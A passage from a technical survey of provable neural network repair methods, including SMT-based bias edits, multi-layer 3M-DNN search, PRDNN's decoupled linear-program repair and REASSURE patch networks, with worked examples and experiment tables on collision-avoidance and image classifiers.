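They ran the loop on an ACAS Xu network that violated a property about when to advise a weak turn or no turn. They changed only the last layer, altering one weight in each of the first two rounds and two in the third, none by more than about 0.003. They stopped the program after several days, while it was still trying to verify the third version. The violations it had found were far apart in the input space, which suggests the fault was widespread.

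Sotoudeh and Thakur later summarised this result as a repair of "only 3 points even after running for a few days". They contrasted it with their own method, which uses a linear program to avoid the case splits and handled more than 150,000 points on the same network in under thirty seconds. The count of three is right, but the comparison is misleading about what took so long. Changing the last layer involves no ReLU cases, so correcting the three points probably took little of that time. The earlier program was checking the entire five-dimensional region when it stopped. Sotoudeh and Thakur's points covered ten two-dimensional slices of that region, and their guarantee applied only to those slices.

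### Guaranteed answers from changed biases

In *Incorrect by Construction*, Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020) used Z3, a general SMT solver, to guarantee a network's answers on a short list of inputs. They had in mind both engineers, who could make sure that a network handles a few critical examples correctly, and attackers, who could plant a wrong answer in a network before sharing it.

The SMT encoding represents each ReLU, v = max(u, 0), as two rules: if u > 0 then v = u, and if u ≤ 0 then v = 0. Papusha and colleagues changed only the biases. A bias is added to a unit's input rather than multiplied by it, so the formulas stay linear even when the biases in every layer change at once. Goldberger and colleagues could change any weight, but only in one layer.

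The test network classified handwritten digits. To keep it small, Papusha and colleagues compressed each image from 784 pixels to 100 numbers, which fed a hidden layer of 33 units. They required the network to keep classifying ten images correctly, one of each digit, and to classify one particular 1 as a 7. No bias could change by more than 0.25. Z3 took four hours to find a solution.

The solution guaranteed all eleven answers, but average accuracy on two sets of other images fell from 93.0% to 87.4%. The planted error also spread, lowering accuracy on 1s from 97.6% to 73.9%. The distribution of the biases looked much the same as before, so inspecting their sizes would probably not reveal the tampering.

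Rounding the network's parameters to 10 bits reduced the time to about 30 minutes per query. Z3 then used the floating-point arithmetic that computers use, rather than exact real numbers. This makes the proof match the running program more closely, although the rounded network differs from the original.

If no change to the biases within the limit would have worked, Z3 could have produced a proof of this. But the test only required Z3 to find some change within the limit, so the result wasn't necessarily the smallest. Minimising the change would have required repeated queries with different limits, as in Goldberger and colleagues' method.

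### Cutting the network to change several layers

Restricting a repair to one layer can rule out smaller changes spread over several layers. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) addressed this with a tool called 3M-DNN, which cuts the network at one or more hidden layers and treats each piece as a separate network. For example, if the tool cuts an eight-layer network at the fifth layer, that layer is the output of the first piece and the input of the second.

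The tool first runs the faulty inputs through the network and records the values at the cut. It then chooses one shift to apply to those values for every faulty input. The first piece must produce the shifted values exactly, and the second must turn them into the right final answers. Each requirement is a single-layer problem, which 3M-DNN solves with Goldberger and colleagues' method. It adds the sizes of the two weight changes for the ℓ₁ norm or takes the larger one for the ℓ∞ norm, and then tries another shift.

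Refaeli and Katz give an example in which the correct class must win by at least 0.1. The smallest single-layer repair has an ℓ₁ size of 2.21. 3M-DNN reduces this to 2.11 by changing one early weight from 0.01 to 0 and one output weight from −1 to 1.1. A different two-layer repair achieves the required margin with a size of 2.02. It changes another weight from 0.01 to 0, in the layer after the cut, and another output weight from −1 to 1.01. 3M-DNN would have to cut the network in a different place to find this repair.

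There are infinitely many possible shifts, so 3M-DNN searches a grid with a fixed step. Its greedy version starts with no shift, tries one step up or down for each unit at the cut, and moves to the option that needs the smallest weight change. With 20 units, each move involves 40 options, and each option requires solving two single-layer problems. Refaeli and Katz also tried random shifts and Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that sometimes explores options that look worse at first. When time runs out, the tool returns the best repair it has found.

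"Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification" tests 3M-DNN on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 units and about 18,000 weights. It compares the greedy version of 3M-DNN with a method that changes only the output layer, in 2,000 tests with one faulty input each and 2,000 with two.

| Faulty inputs | Method | Average ℓ∞ change | Average accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
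| 1 | Output layer only | 0.0307 | 93.94% |
| 1 | Two layers | 0.0305 | 93.97% |
| 2 | Output layer only | 0.0464 | 91.63% |
| 2 | Two layers | 0.0459 | 91.78% |

Changing a second layer made the repairs only about 1% smaller and barely affected accuracy. The single-layer method usually finished within a minute, while the two-layer search took longer, up to its limit of 1,000 seconds. The greedy search was almost certain to find a smaller repair, because it starts from a shift of zero, which reproduces the output-layer repair. The only test with three layers ran for an hour on one input and found a change of 0.251, which left the network with 88.6% accuracy.

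A separate comparison gives better evidence that the size of a change matters. In 100 tests with one faulty input each, random shifts produced an average change of 0.152 and left the network with an average accuracy of 69%. The greedy search produced an average change of 0.013 and left it with 94%. All of these repairs corrected the chosen input, so avoiding very large changes clearly helped preserve accuracy, though the much smaller reductions in size from changing a second layer made little difference.

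Every repair that 3M-DNN returns is correct on the listed inputs if its verifier is sound. But unlike the single-layer method, 3M-DNN can miss a repair that exists, and it can't prove that the one it returns is the smallest.

### The complexity of repair

Correcting a list of points by changing one layer is no harder than verifying a network, because the repair can be encoded as a verification problem with the weight changes as inputs. In the worst case it is just as hard, so even single-layer repair is NP-hard. Any verification problem can be turned into a repair problem by placing a new layer in front of the network, with the number 1 as its only input. The new layer's weights then determine the values that enter the original network, so finding suitable weights is the same problem as finding an input with a particular output, which is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

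Repairing a whole region adds a second kind of requirement. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) writes the problem in this form:

∃θ ∀x ∈ P: N(x; θ) ∈ Q

The formula requires a single set of weights θ that produces an allowed output for every input x in the region P. If it instead required only that each input have some weights that work, a different network could handle each input, and the task would usually be trivial. The problem resembles a game in which a repairer chooses the weights and an opponent then looks for an input that makes them fail. Goldberger and colleagues' loop repeats these two steps, each time choosing weights that have to work only for the inputs the opponent has already found.

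Complexity classes follow the same pattern. An NP problem is to decide whether something exists that passes a quick computer check, such as an input that violates a property. A co-NP problem is to decide whether every candidate passes such a check, as in proving that a property holds. Σ₂ᵖ combines the two, with "there exists" followed by "for all".

Wurm proves that region repair belongs to Σ₂ᵖ if the changed weights must come from a finite grid, such as the values that a fixed number of bits can store. Once the weights are fixed, only a verification problem remains. But five 8-bit weights have about 1.1 trillion combinations, and trying them all could require a full verification run for each one.

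Wurm places the problem in ∃∀ℝ when the weights can be any real numbers. This class has the same "there exists, for all" pattern, but its conditions are polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. The polynomials arise because region repair involves products of unknown weights and unknown inputs, even if only one layer changes.

Membership in a class only limits how hard a problem can be. A complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in the class. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* describes region repair as complete for the second level, but four years later Wurm only conjectures completeness for both the grid and real-number versions. Wurm does prove Σ₂ᵖ-completeness for the related problem of finding a backdoor trigger made from a finite set of pixel values. No method can solve every case of that problem with a polynomial number of calls to a verifier,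 unless a widely believed assumption in complexity theory is false. If the conjecture holds for grid weights, the same limit applies to repair. These are worst-case results, so a particular network may still be easy to repair.

Wurm points out that repair tools typically search over real weights and then round them to a grid, which is a different problem from searching the grid directly. A change proved correct before rounding may therefore fail afterwards.

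## Turning repair into a linear program, 2021

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoided these hardness results with PRDNN, a method that converts the faulty network into an equivalent one with two sets of weights and then repairs only one of the sets. In the converted network, a linear program can find the smallest change to any single layer. Goldberger and colleagues could do this only for the output layer and needed a verifier for the others. The conversion replaces the NP-hard problem with a different one, whose solutions may not work in the original network.

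### The two effects of a weight

The paper's running example is a network with one input x and three ReLU units. For positive inputs, only two of the units matter:

h₂ = ReLU(x), h₃ = ReLU(x − 1)

y = −h₂ + h₃

Between 0 and 1 only h₂ is active, and y = −x. Above 1 both units are active, their slopes cancel, and y stays at −1.

Suppose the weight from x into h₃ rises from 1 to 2. The unit now computes ReLU(2x − 1), so it turns on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1. Where it is on, y = x − 1, so the piece that used to be flat now slopes upwards. This single change moves the boundary between two linear regions and alters the function inside one of them, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call coupling.

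Coupling forces a solver to split into cases. At x = 0.75, h₃ is off in the original network. As the weight w into h₃ increases, the output stays at −0.75 until w reaches 4/3, then rises by 0.75 for every unit added to w. A linear program cannot represent that bend, and a deep network has many such bends, which depend on one another.

### An activation channel and a value channel

A decoupled network contains two copies of every layer. The activation channel determines which units are on, and the value channel computes the output. The network processes an input in two passes:

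1. The activation channel runs like an ordinary network, and the program records which units are on.
2. The value channel receives the same input, but each of its units follows the record. A unit that is on passes its own input through unchanged, even if that input is negative. A unit that is off outputs zero.

Both channels start with the original weights, so the decoupled network initially gives the same outputs as the original. The repair changes only the value channel. In the example, raising the value weight into h₃ from 1 to 2 still changes the slope to the right of x = 1, but h₃ continues to turn on at x = 1 because the activation channel hasn't changed.

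The general definition covers other activation functions too. Let A⁽ⁱ⁾ and V⁽ⁱ⁾ be the weight matrices of layer i in the activation and value channels, with each bias written as a weight on a constant input of 1. Then:

a⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(A⁽ⁱ⁾a⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾)

v⁽ⁱ⁾ = T⁽ⁱ⁾(V⁽ⁱ⁾v⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾)

Here T⁽ⁱ⁾ is the tangent to σ at the point where the activation channel evaluates it. For a ReLU, the tangent is the identity when the unit is on and zero when it is off. For tanh, which is S-shaped, it is a sloping line. If a unit in the activation channel receives −1, the matching value unit applies the line −0.762 + 0.42(u + 1) to its own input u. At u = −1 the line equals tanh(−1), so the two channels agree before the repair. At u = −0.5 the line gives −0.552, whereas tanh(−0.5) is −0.462.

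Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Correcting Deep Neural Networks with Small, Generalizing Patches* introduced the design under the name "frozen network". Its method changed one weight at a time. Each requirement allows an interval of changes to that weight, so the program looked for a change that lay in as many intervals as possible, applied it, and moved on to another weight. In one test, an ACAS Xu network advised an aircraft to make a weak left turn towards another aircraft close behind it. Changing five of the network's roughly 13,000 weights raised the share of satisfied requirements from 99.6% to 99.98%. In a second test, which aimed to make the advice more symmetrical, the share rose from 88.5% to 97.0%. PRDNN instead solves for a whole layer at once, and either satisfies every requirement or proves that no change to that layer can.

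### Why one layer gives linear equations

For a ReLU network with a fixed input x, the on and off states form a diagonal matrix D⁽ⁱ⁾ for each layer, with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The output of a three-layer value channel is then a plain product of matrices:

N(x) = V⁽³⁾D⁽²⁾V⁽²⁾D⁽¹⁾V⁽¹⁾x

Adding a matrix of changes Δ to the middle layer gives:

N′(x; Δ) = V⁽³⁾D⁽²⁾(V⁽²⁾ + Δ)D⁽¹⁾V⁽¹⁾x = N(x) + (V⁽³⁾D⁽²⁾) Δ (D⁽¹⁾V⁽¹⁾x)

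Neither of the factors around Δ depends on Δ. The left factor describes how the later layers pass on a change, and the right factor holds the values that arrive from the earlier layers. The output is therefore linear in Δ, apart from the constant N(x). If Δ is written as one long list of numbers, the equation becomes:

N′(x; Δ) = N(x) + JˣΔ

Jˣ is the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each output changes with each weight. Any differentiable network has one. In an ordinary network, the equation is only an approximation for small weight changes, because a larger change may switch units on or off, which alters the D matrices. In the decoupled network, the equation is exact for weight changes of any size.

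The repair keeps the linear regions where they are. The D matrices in the same product depend only on the activation channel, which the repair does not change. These matrices are constant throughout each linear region of the original network, so the repaired network is also affine there.

The argument holds only if the repair changes a single layer, because changing two would again multiply unknowns together. To repair several layers, Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest using quadratic programming or repairing the layers one after another.

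### The linear program, with a worked example

Suppose each input x in a finite set X has linear requirements on its output, written Cₓy ≤ dₓ. Substituting the equation for N′ gives the whole repair problem:

minimise ‖Δ‖ subject to Cₓ(N(x) + JˣΔ) ≤ dₓ for all x ∈ X

The unknowns are the weight changes in one layer. A classifier with nine classes needs eight inequalities per image, one for each wrong class, so 752 images give 6,016 inequalities. The linear program can minimize either the ℓ₁ or the ℓ∞ norm of the weight changes.

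In the running example, the original outputs are −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur require:

−1 ≤ N′(0.5) ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ N′(1.5) ≤ 0

They repair the first value layer. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights from x into h₁, h₂ and h₃, and let Δ₄ be the change to the bias of h₃. At x = 0.5 only h₂ is on, so only Δ₂ affects the output. At x = 1.5 both h₂ and h₃ are on:

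N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

The requirement at 0.5 means that Δ₂ must lie between 0.6 and 1. A positive Δ₂ pushes the output at 1.5 further down, so the smallest choice, 0.6, is also the best one for the other point. The output at 1.5 is then −1.9 + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄, which must rise by at least 1.7. Raising it through Δ₃ is cheaper than through Δ₄, because each unit of Δ₃ adds 1.5 to the output. The smallest repair in the ℓ₁ norm is therefore Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.133, with no other changes. Substituting these values gives:

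N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8

N′(1.5) = −1 − 0.9 + 1.7 = −0.2

Both outputs satisfy the requirements, though each lies exactly on the edge of its allowed range.

The repair works only in the decoupled network. If someone copied the new weights into an ordinary network, h₃ would turn on at about x = 0.47 instead of x = 1, and the output at 0.5 would be −0.733, which is outside the allowed range. An ordinary network can meet both requirements, for example if the weights into h₂ and h₃ change by 0.6 and 1.2 and the bias of h₃ changes by −0.1, but the linear program doesn't search for such a solution.

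The repaired function also jumps at x = 1, from −1.6 just to the left to about −0.47 just to the right. An ordinary ReLU network is continuous, so its output cannot jump. Fu and Li (2021) raise this as an objection to decoupling in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*. After the repair, two almost identical inputs on either side of a boundary can get very different outputs, even if the original network gave them similar outputs.

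### From whole regions to their corners

For polytope repair, the linear program would need infinitely many constraints, but decoupling reduces them to a finite list. Within one linear region the network is affine, so it maps a polytope to another polytope, whose corners are images of the first one's corners. If the outputs at all the corners satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so do the outputs everywhere in between. Sotoudeh and Thakur call these corners key points. Because the repair can't move the regions, the algorithm can list the key points before it solves for any weights.

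Their example requires the same network's output to stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The interval contains parts of two linear regions, which meet at x = 1, so there are four key points: 0.5, 1 from the left, 1 from the right, and 1.5. The point x = 1 counts twice because a repair can change the function differently on each side of it.

| Key point | Output after changes to the first value layer | Output with Δ₂ = −0.2 |
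|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ | −0.4 |
| 1, from the left | −1 − Δ₂ | −0.8 |
| 1, from the right | −1 − Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ | −0.7 |

The printed paper gives the same formula, −1 − Δ₂, for both sides of x = 1. This appears to be a mistake, because h₃ is active to the right of 1, where its weight and bias affect the output. Under the printed constraints, the changes Δ₂ = −0.2, Δ₃ = 0.3 and Δ₄ = −0.4 would count as a valid repair, even though the output just to the right of 1 would be −0.9.

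The slip doesn't affect the paper's answer. Δ₂ must be at least −0.2 to meet the requirement at 0.5 and at most −0.2 to meet the requirement at 1 from the left, so it must be exactly −0.2. With Δ₃ and Δ₄ at zero, all four outputs are within bounds, and no smaller repair is possible. This repair also leaves no gap at x = 1, and it would work equally well in an ordinary network, because h₂ still turns on at x = 0.

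To find the key points, a program has to list the linear regions inside the polytope. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gave an exact method, ExactLine, for a straight line through the input space. It divides the line into segments on which the network is affine. A ReLU bends the function only where its input crosses zero, so the program can go through the network layer by layer and cut the line at those crossings. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes a tool for such calculations on low-dimensional parts of the input space. PRDNN uses this tool for lines and two-dimensional polygons.

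Region repair is still hard because it requires listing regions. PRDNN runs in time polynomial in the number of corners, which can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The problem Wurm classifies concerns a network's own weights and also limits how many parameters may change. A linear program can minimise the sum or the maximum of the changes, but not their number.

### Repairing photographs that most classifiers misread

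Sotoudeh and Thakur first tested point repair on SqueezeNet, using the 752 difficult photographs from its nine classes. They tried to repair each of ten layers separately and measured drawdown on about 500 standard photographs. As a baseline, they fine-tuned all the weights by gradient descent until the network classified every repair image correctly. *Editable Neural Networks* (2020) describes this procedure as its simplest editor. They ran the baseline with two batch sizes, which account for the ranges in the table.

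| Images repaired | Drawdown, best layer | Drawdown, worst layer | Drawdown, fine-tuning | Time, best layer | Time, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 39.0% | 8.2–10.2% | 1 min 39 s | 5–9 min |
| 200 | 1.1% | 40.8% | 9.6% | 2 min 51 s | 12–27 min |
| 400 | 5.1% | 51.4% | 11.1–13.8% | 4 min 45 s | 34–69 min |
| 752 | 5.3% | 58.8% | 13.4–15.4% | 8 min 28 s | 82–153 min |

With up to 400 images, PRDNN found a repair in every layer. With all 752, it found repairs in seven layers, ran out of time on one, and proved that the remaining two had no repair. An engineer who has such a proof can stop adjusting settings and try another layer, although the proof rules out only changes to the value channel of that one layer.

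The choice of layer affected drawdown far more than the minimality of the repair did. Every repair was the smallest possible for its layer, including the one that lowered accuracy by 58.8 percentage points. This casts doubt on Sotoudeh and Thakur's explanation that drawdown was low because each repair is guaranteed to be minimal. Repairs to later layers lowered accuracy less than repairs to earlier ones, which is a useful rule of thumb for networks of this kind.

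Repair also compares less favourably with fine-tuning than the headline figures suggest. The 5.3% drawdown is for the best layer, which Sotoudeh and Thakur picked using the same photographs they used to measure drawdown. Repair takes 8 minutes 28 seconds only if the layer to repair is already known. Trying all the layers took 1 hour 26 minutes in parallel or 4 hours 10 minutes in sequence, compared with about 1.4 to 2.6 hours for fine-tuning. The experiment also couldn't measure generalization, because the difficult photographs have no common feature.

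A gentler form of fine-tuning changed a single layer, penalised large changes, and stopped when accuracy on held-out repair images began to fall. It caused no drawdown, but got at most 28% of the repair images right.

Fu and Li later used PRDNN to repair the last layer of a different image classifier, a version of AlexNet with ten classes and about 60 million parameters. Accuracy on standard images fell from 83.1% to 82.1% after a repair of 10 images, and to 68.9% after a repair of 50. The second drop is much larger than SqueezeNet's after a repair of fifteen times as many images. The low drawdown on SqueezeNet evidently doesn't carry over to every network, though Fu and Li were testing PRDNN as a rival to their own method, and repairing another layer might have worked better.

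### Repairing every density of fog

The next experiment tested polytope repair on the MNIST 3×100 digit classifier, using lines from clear images to their foggy copies. A hundred lines crossed about 80 linear regions each, which produced 16,024 key points in total. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired either the second layer, which has about 10,000 parameters, or the third, which has about 1,000. They left out the first layer because its 784 inputs would have given the linear program too many unknowns.

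Fine-tuning can't use a whole line as training data, so it used random points from the lines, equal in number to the key points. The table shows its results at the better of two learning rates. Each cell gives the drawdown on clear digits, then the generalization to other foggy digits, in percentage points.

| Lines | Key points | PRDNN, layer 2 | PRDNN, layer 3 | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
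| 10 | 1,730 | 1.3 / 30.7 | 5.7 / 32.1 | 8.3 / 27.5 |
| 25 | 4,314 | 1.8 / 35.5 | 5.5 / 38.3 | 3.8 / 51.0 |
| 50 | 8,354 | 2.6 / 38.3 | 5.9 / 44.5 | 4.7 / 55.8 |
| 100 | 16,024 | 2.4 / 42.9 | 5.9 / 46.0 | 3.2 / 60.0 |

With ten lines, PRDNN was better on both measures, whichever layer it repaired. With 25 or more, fine-tuning generalized better and did less damage than the layer 3 repair. With 100 lines, fine-tuning took 1.6 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for layer 3 and nearly 11 minutes for layer 2. But fine-tuning depended heavily on its settings. With the other learning rate and 50 lines, training got stuck and left the network close to guessing.

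The guarantee covers 100 particular digits at every density of fog. On foggy digits in general, the layer 3 repair reached an accuracy of 65.5%, while the fine-tuned network reached 79.5%. Fine-tuning, with a few settings tried, is therefore the better choice when the main goal is a network that is accurate on foggy digits. PRDNN is better for a fixed list of cases that the network must not get wrong. The two methods can also be combined. Listing the linear regions on all 100 lines took only a second, and the same calculation could check whether a fine-tuned network is correct along each line. PRDNN could then repair the network on any line where it fails.

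On the second layer, PRDNN spent 624 of its 656 seconds on the linear program. On SqueezeNet, it spent a large part of its time calculating Jacobians, because the software had no efficient routine for them.

### Ten slices of a collision-avoidance network

For the last experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur returned to the standard test case, ACAS Xu network N₂,₉ and property φ₈. The property covers a five-dimensional region, but they could list the linear regions of a network this size in at most two dimensions, so they repaired the network on ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices that contained violations.

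φ₈ caused a further difficulty because it accepts either weak left or clear of conflict, and a linear program can't express "either of these". At each key point, Sotoudeh and Thakur required whichever of the two the original network preferred. A network that meets this stricter requirement at a point also satisfies φ₈ there, but the program may reject repairs that φ₈ would have allowed.

The corner argument also works only if the same requirement is imposed at every corner of a region. Suppose weak left, clear of conflict and strong right have scores of 0, 10 and 1 at one corner, and 10, 0 and 1 at another. The lowest score wins, so both corners satisfy φ₈. Halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 1, and the network advises a strong right turn. The paper describes choosing the advisory separately at each key point, which would not rule out this case. Cutting such a region along the line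 where the original network scores the two permitted advisories equally would rule it out.

Repairing all ten slices took 21.2 seconds. The linear program had a solution only for the last layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur then tested the repaired network on 5,466 violations from other slices, and the repair corrected 5,176 of them (94.7%). It introduced no errors on 5,466 points that the original network had handled correctly.

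Ordinary fine-tuning did badly on this task, as described earlier, but it had few errors to learn from. The violations occupy a tiny part of each slice, so the original network got only three of the random points used for fine-tuning wrong. The gentler version of fine-tuning had the same disadvantage, yet it corrected all 5,466 violations from the other slices when it changed either of the last two layers. Whichever layer it changed, it broke less than 1% of the correct answers and finished within three seconds. However, it left between 10 and 50 of its own repair points wrong, so it cannot guarantee a correct answer on any particular input.

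Decoupling contributed little to this result. No ReLU follows the last layer of an ACAS Xu network, so a change there cannot switch any unit on or off. The new last layer would work just as well in the original network, with no second channel and no gaps. The repair was fast because it reduced each slice to its key points and relied on the kind of linear program that Goldberger and colleagues had already used for output layers.

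### What "smallest" means here

PRDNN guarantees a minimal change only within a single layer, in the value channel of a decoupled network, and under the chosen norm. The smallest change to an ordinary network can be quite different. In Goldberger and colleagues' example with two inputs, a margin of 0.1 required a first-layer change of 0.721, because h₁ had to turn on. In the decoupled version, h₁ stays off and h₂ stays on, but an "on" unit can output a negative number. Changing each of h₂'s two weights by 0.293 lowers its output from 2 to −0.05, which gives the required margin.

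The decoupled repair is less than half the size because it lets a unit do something that no ReLU can do. Repair sizes in the two kinds of network are therefore not comparable, and a smaller repair from PRDNN isn't necessarily better.

In other cases an ordinary network has a repair but its decoupled version has none. In an example from Tao and colleagues, no straight line meets the requirements at three points in one linear region, and PRDNN fails because it keeps every boundary fixed. When the linear program has no solution, the original network may still be repairable, even by changes to the same layer.

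### The cost of a second channel

A decoupled network needs more storage and computation than the original. A simple implementation doubles the number of weights. Tao and colleagues point out that a careful one needs to store only the original network and the one repaired layer, since the other value layers are identical to their activation layers. In their tests, a repaired digit classifier took 0.35 seconds to process 10,000 images, compared with 0.2 seconds for the original. This overhead doesn't increase with the number of repaired inputs.

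Memory during the repair is a tighter limit. The linear program has an unknown for each weight in the layer, and the Jacobian has a row for each output of each repaired input. When Tao and colleagues tried to correct 50 images with PRDNN, it ran out of memory on both ResNet152 and VGG19. A poor implementation is an unlikely explanation, because they used their own faster version of PRDNN and Thakur was an author of both their paper and the PRDNN paper.

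### More than two dimensions

The theory of key points holds in any number of dimensions, but the method is restricted to lines and flat slices because it has to list the regions. If the expected number of regions grows like mⁿ, a network with the 300 units of ACAS Xu would have on the order of 90,000 regions in a two-dimensional slice and about 2.4 trillion in the full five-dimensional input space. Constant factors could change these figures considerably, but not enough to make it practical to list every region in the full space.

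PRDNN can repair three-dimensional regions if the network is small enough. Fu and Li used a simplified collision-avoidance network, HCAS, with three inputs and 125 hidden units. Another tool supplied 87 regions where the network violated a property about when to turn strongly to the right, and PRDNN repaired all of them. Finding the regions' corners took 25 seconds, and solving the linear program took less than one. The repair lowered the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 85.6%.

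Fu and Li also checked 79 regions where the other aircraft approached from the opposite side and the network had behaved correctly. Repairing 20 or 50 of the faulty regions broke 8% of these correct ones, but repairing all 87 broke none. PRDNN guarantees only the behaviour in its specification, so the specification has to include the correct behaviour that matters as well as the faults.

PRDNN cannot process full polytopes of images. Tao and colleagues rotated each of five foggy images of the digit 8 to seven angles and required the network to classify every blend of an image's seven versions as an 8. They therefore gave PRDNN 3,187 two-dimensional pieces of the resulting polytopes, with 12,394 distinct corners. It repaired the network on all the pieces in a little over an hour. Accuracy on related images outside the repair set rose by 54 to 62 percentage points, but the network still misclassified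 some blends that lay between the pieces.

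## Patch networks and repairs that keep the architecture, 2021 to 2025

PRDNN turns repair into a linear program by giving the network a second channel. This makes the network larger, can make its output discontinuous, and can change its behavior on inputs far from the fault. Fu and Li later addressed these problems by leaving the original network unchanged and adding a small network that acts only near the fault. Tao and colleagues instead dropped the second channel and changed the original weights under extra constraints, so the repaired network keeps its original size and structure.

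### A patch for one linear region

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, finds the linear region around a faulty input. The network is affine there, so adding another affine function, p(x) = cx + d, can move the outputs into the allowed range. REASSURE uses a linear program to find the c and d that minimise the largest change in output in the region. Earlier methods minimised the change in weights instead.

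The one-input network from earlier shows the steps. Suppose its inputs run from −2 to 4, and its output must stay between −0.1 and 0.1 whenever x is zero or less. A single linear region covers the inputs from −2 to 0, where the output falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The patch must lower the output by at least 0.4 at x = −2 and raise it by at least 0.4 at x = 0. The smallest patch that does both is p(x) = 0.4x + 0.4. The repaired output then falls from 0.1 to −0.1 across the region.

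On its own, this patch would also raise the output by 2 at x = 4. REASSURE therefore multiplies out its effect with a support network, which equals 1 inside the region and drops to 0 just outside it. Each side of the region is a linear inequality. Let s be the amount by which an input satisfies that inequality, so that s is negative outside. Two ReLUs turn s into a ramp:

r(s) = ReLU(γs + 1) − ReLU(γs)

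The ramp is 1 when s is zero or more, and 0 when s is −1/γ or less. For a region with k sides, the support network g and the finished patch h are:

g(x) = ReLU(r(s₁) + … + r(sₖ) − k + 1)

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + Kg(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + Kg(x) − K)

The constant K is at least as large as the maximum absolute value of p over the input space. Inside the region, g is 1, so the two K terms cancel and h equals p. Where g is 0, both ReLUs output zero, so the original network's output is unchanged.

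With γ = 10 and K = 2, the patch in the example falls from 0.4 at x = 0 to zero at about x = 0.02. The repaired function is continuous, unlike PRDNN's, but its output drops from −0.1 to −0.49 over that interval. Fu and Li had objected that PRDNN can give very different outputs for two almost identical inputs on either side of a boundary. Their patch can do nearly the same, and a larger γ makes the slope steeper.

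In one dimension, the linear program only has to check two endpoints. An image classifier's region can have too many corners to list, so Fu and Li use linear-programming duality instead. An affine function stays below a bound throughout a region exactly when non-negative multiples of the region's inequalities can be added together to prove that bound. The multipliers become extra unknowns in the linear program.

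The paper's illustration shows why a patch must meet the output requirement at every corner of the faulty region. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output must be between 0 and 2. In the faulty region, the original output is 3 at the corner (1, 1) and 0 at the corner (0.2, 0.4). The printed patch, −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, corrects the output at the first corner but lowers it to −0.3 at the second. This must be a slip, because the linear program would have rejected that patch. The patch 1/3 − x₁ − x₂/3 meets the requirement at all four corners, and its largest change to the output is also 1.

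When two faulty regions touch, adding both patches would correct their shared boundary twice. REASSURE instead applies the first patch to both regions, then adds the difference between the two patches on the second region only.

### Local repairs that don't generalise

Fu and Li prove that for a large enough γ, REASSURE satisfies the specification, changes nothing in regions that don't touch the repaired one, and doesn't make any correct neighbouring region incorrect. They give no rule for how large γ must be, and leave that to future work.

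In the REASSURE paper's tests, the repairs were local. On HCAS, the simplified collision-avoidance network, REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty regions in about 2.5 seconds. Accuracy went from 97.9% to 97.8%, compared with 85.6% after PRDNN's repair, and none of the 79 correct regions on the opposite side became faulty. REASSURE also removed all 100 watermarks from Goldberger and colleagues' digit classifier and left its accuracy at 96.8%, whereas Goldberger and colleagues' own minimal weight change had reduced it to about 5%.

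On a larger digit classifier, REASSURE apparently corrected the faulty images it was given and almost nothing else. The original network got 98.0% of test images right, and repairing 10, 20, 50 and 100 faulty images raised this to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0%. The faulty images came from the same test set of 10,000, so correcting 100 of them adds exactly one percentage point. Tao and colleagues later measured this directly on foggy digits and found that REASSURE had zero drawdown and zero generalization on all three of their networks.

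Each repaired region also makes the network bigger. Tao and colleagues calculated that one region adds 164,851 parameters to the MNIST 3×100 network, which starts with 89,610. When they repaired 500 regions of the 9×100 network, it grew from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million and took a minute to process one image. Their count includes an inequality for every hidden unit, and many of these are redundant. On HCAS, Fu and Li found that only about 3 of 125 inequalities per region were needed, which left 66 new parameters per region. Even so, 87 such patches would nearly triple the size of a network with about 3,000 parameters.

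For large networks, Fu and Li attach the patch to a late layer, whose values describe features of the image instead of pixels. On their version of AlexNet, this reduced the added parameters to about 500,000 per region, roughly a thousandth of what a patch on the pixels would need. Repairing 50 images lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%, a much smaller loss than PRDNN's. However, the patch then covers a region of feature values instead of pixel values, so it can also affect images that look quite different from the repaired one but have similar features.

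### Is REASSURE sound and complete?

Fu and Li called REASSURE the first sound and complete repair method for ReLU networks, but Tao and colleagues argue that it is neither. In their simplest counterexample, two faulty points in the same linear region have conflicting requirements. REASSURE builds a patch for each point, doesn't detect the conflict, and returns a network that is still wrong instead of reporting failure. The same can happen if one linear region overlaps two polytopes with different requirements. If two neighbouring regions have different requirements, the fading patches may violate both on the shared boundary.

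Their argument against REASSURE's completeness uses the earlier example of three points, at x = 2.5, 3 and 3.5, that no single straight line can satisfy. REASSURE puts one affine patch on the region that contains them, so it fails to find a repair even though one exists.

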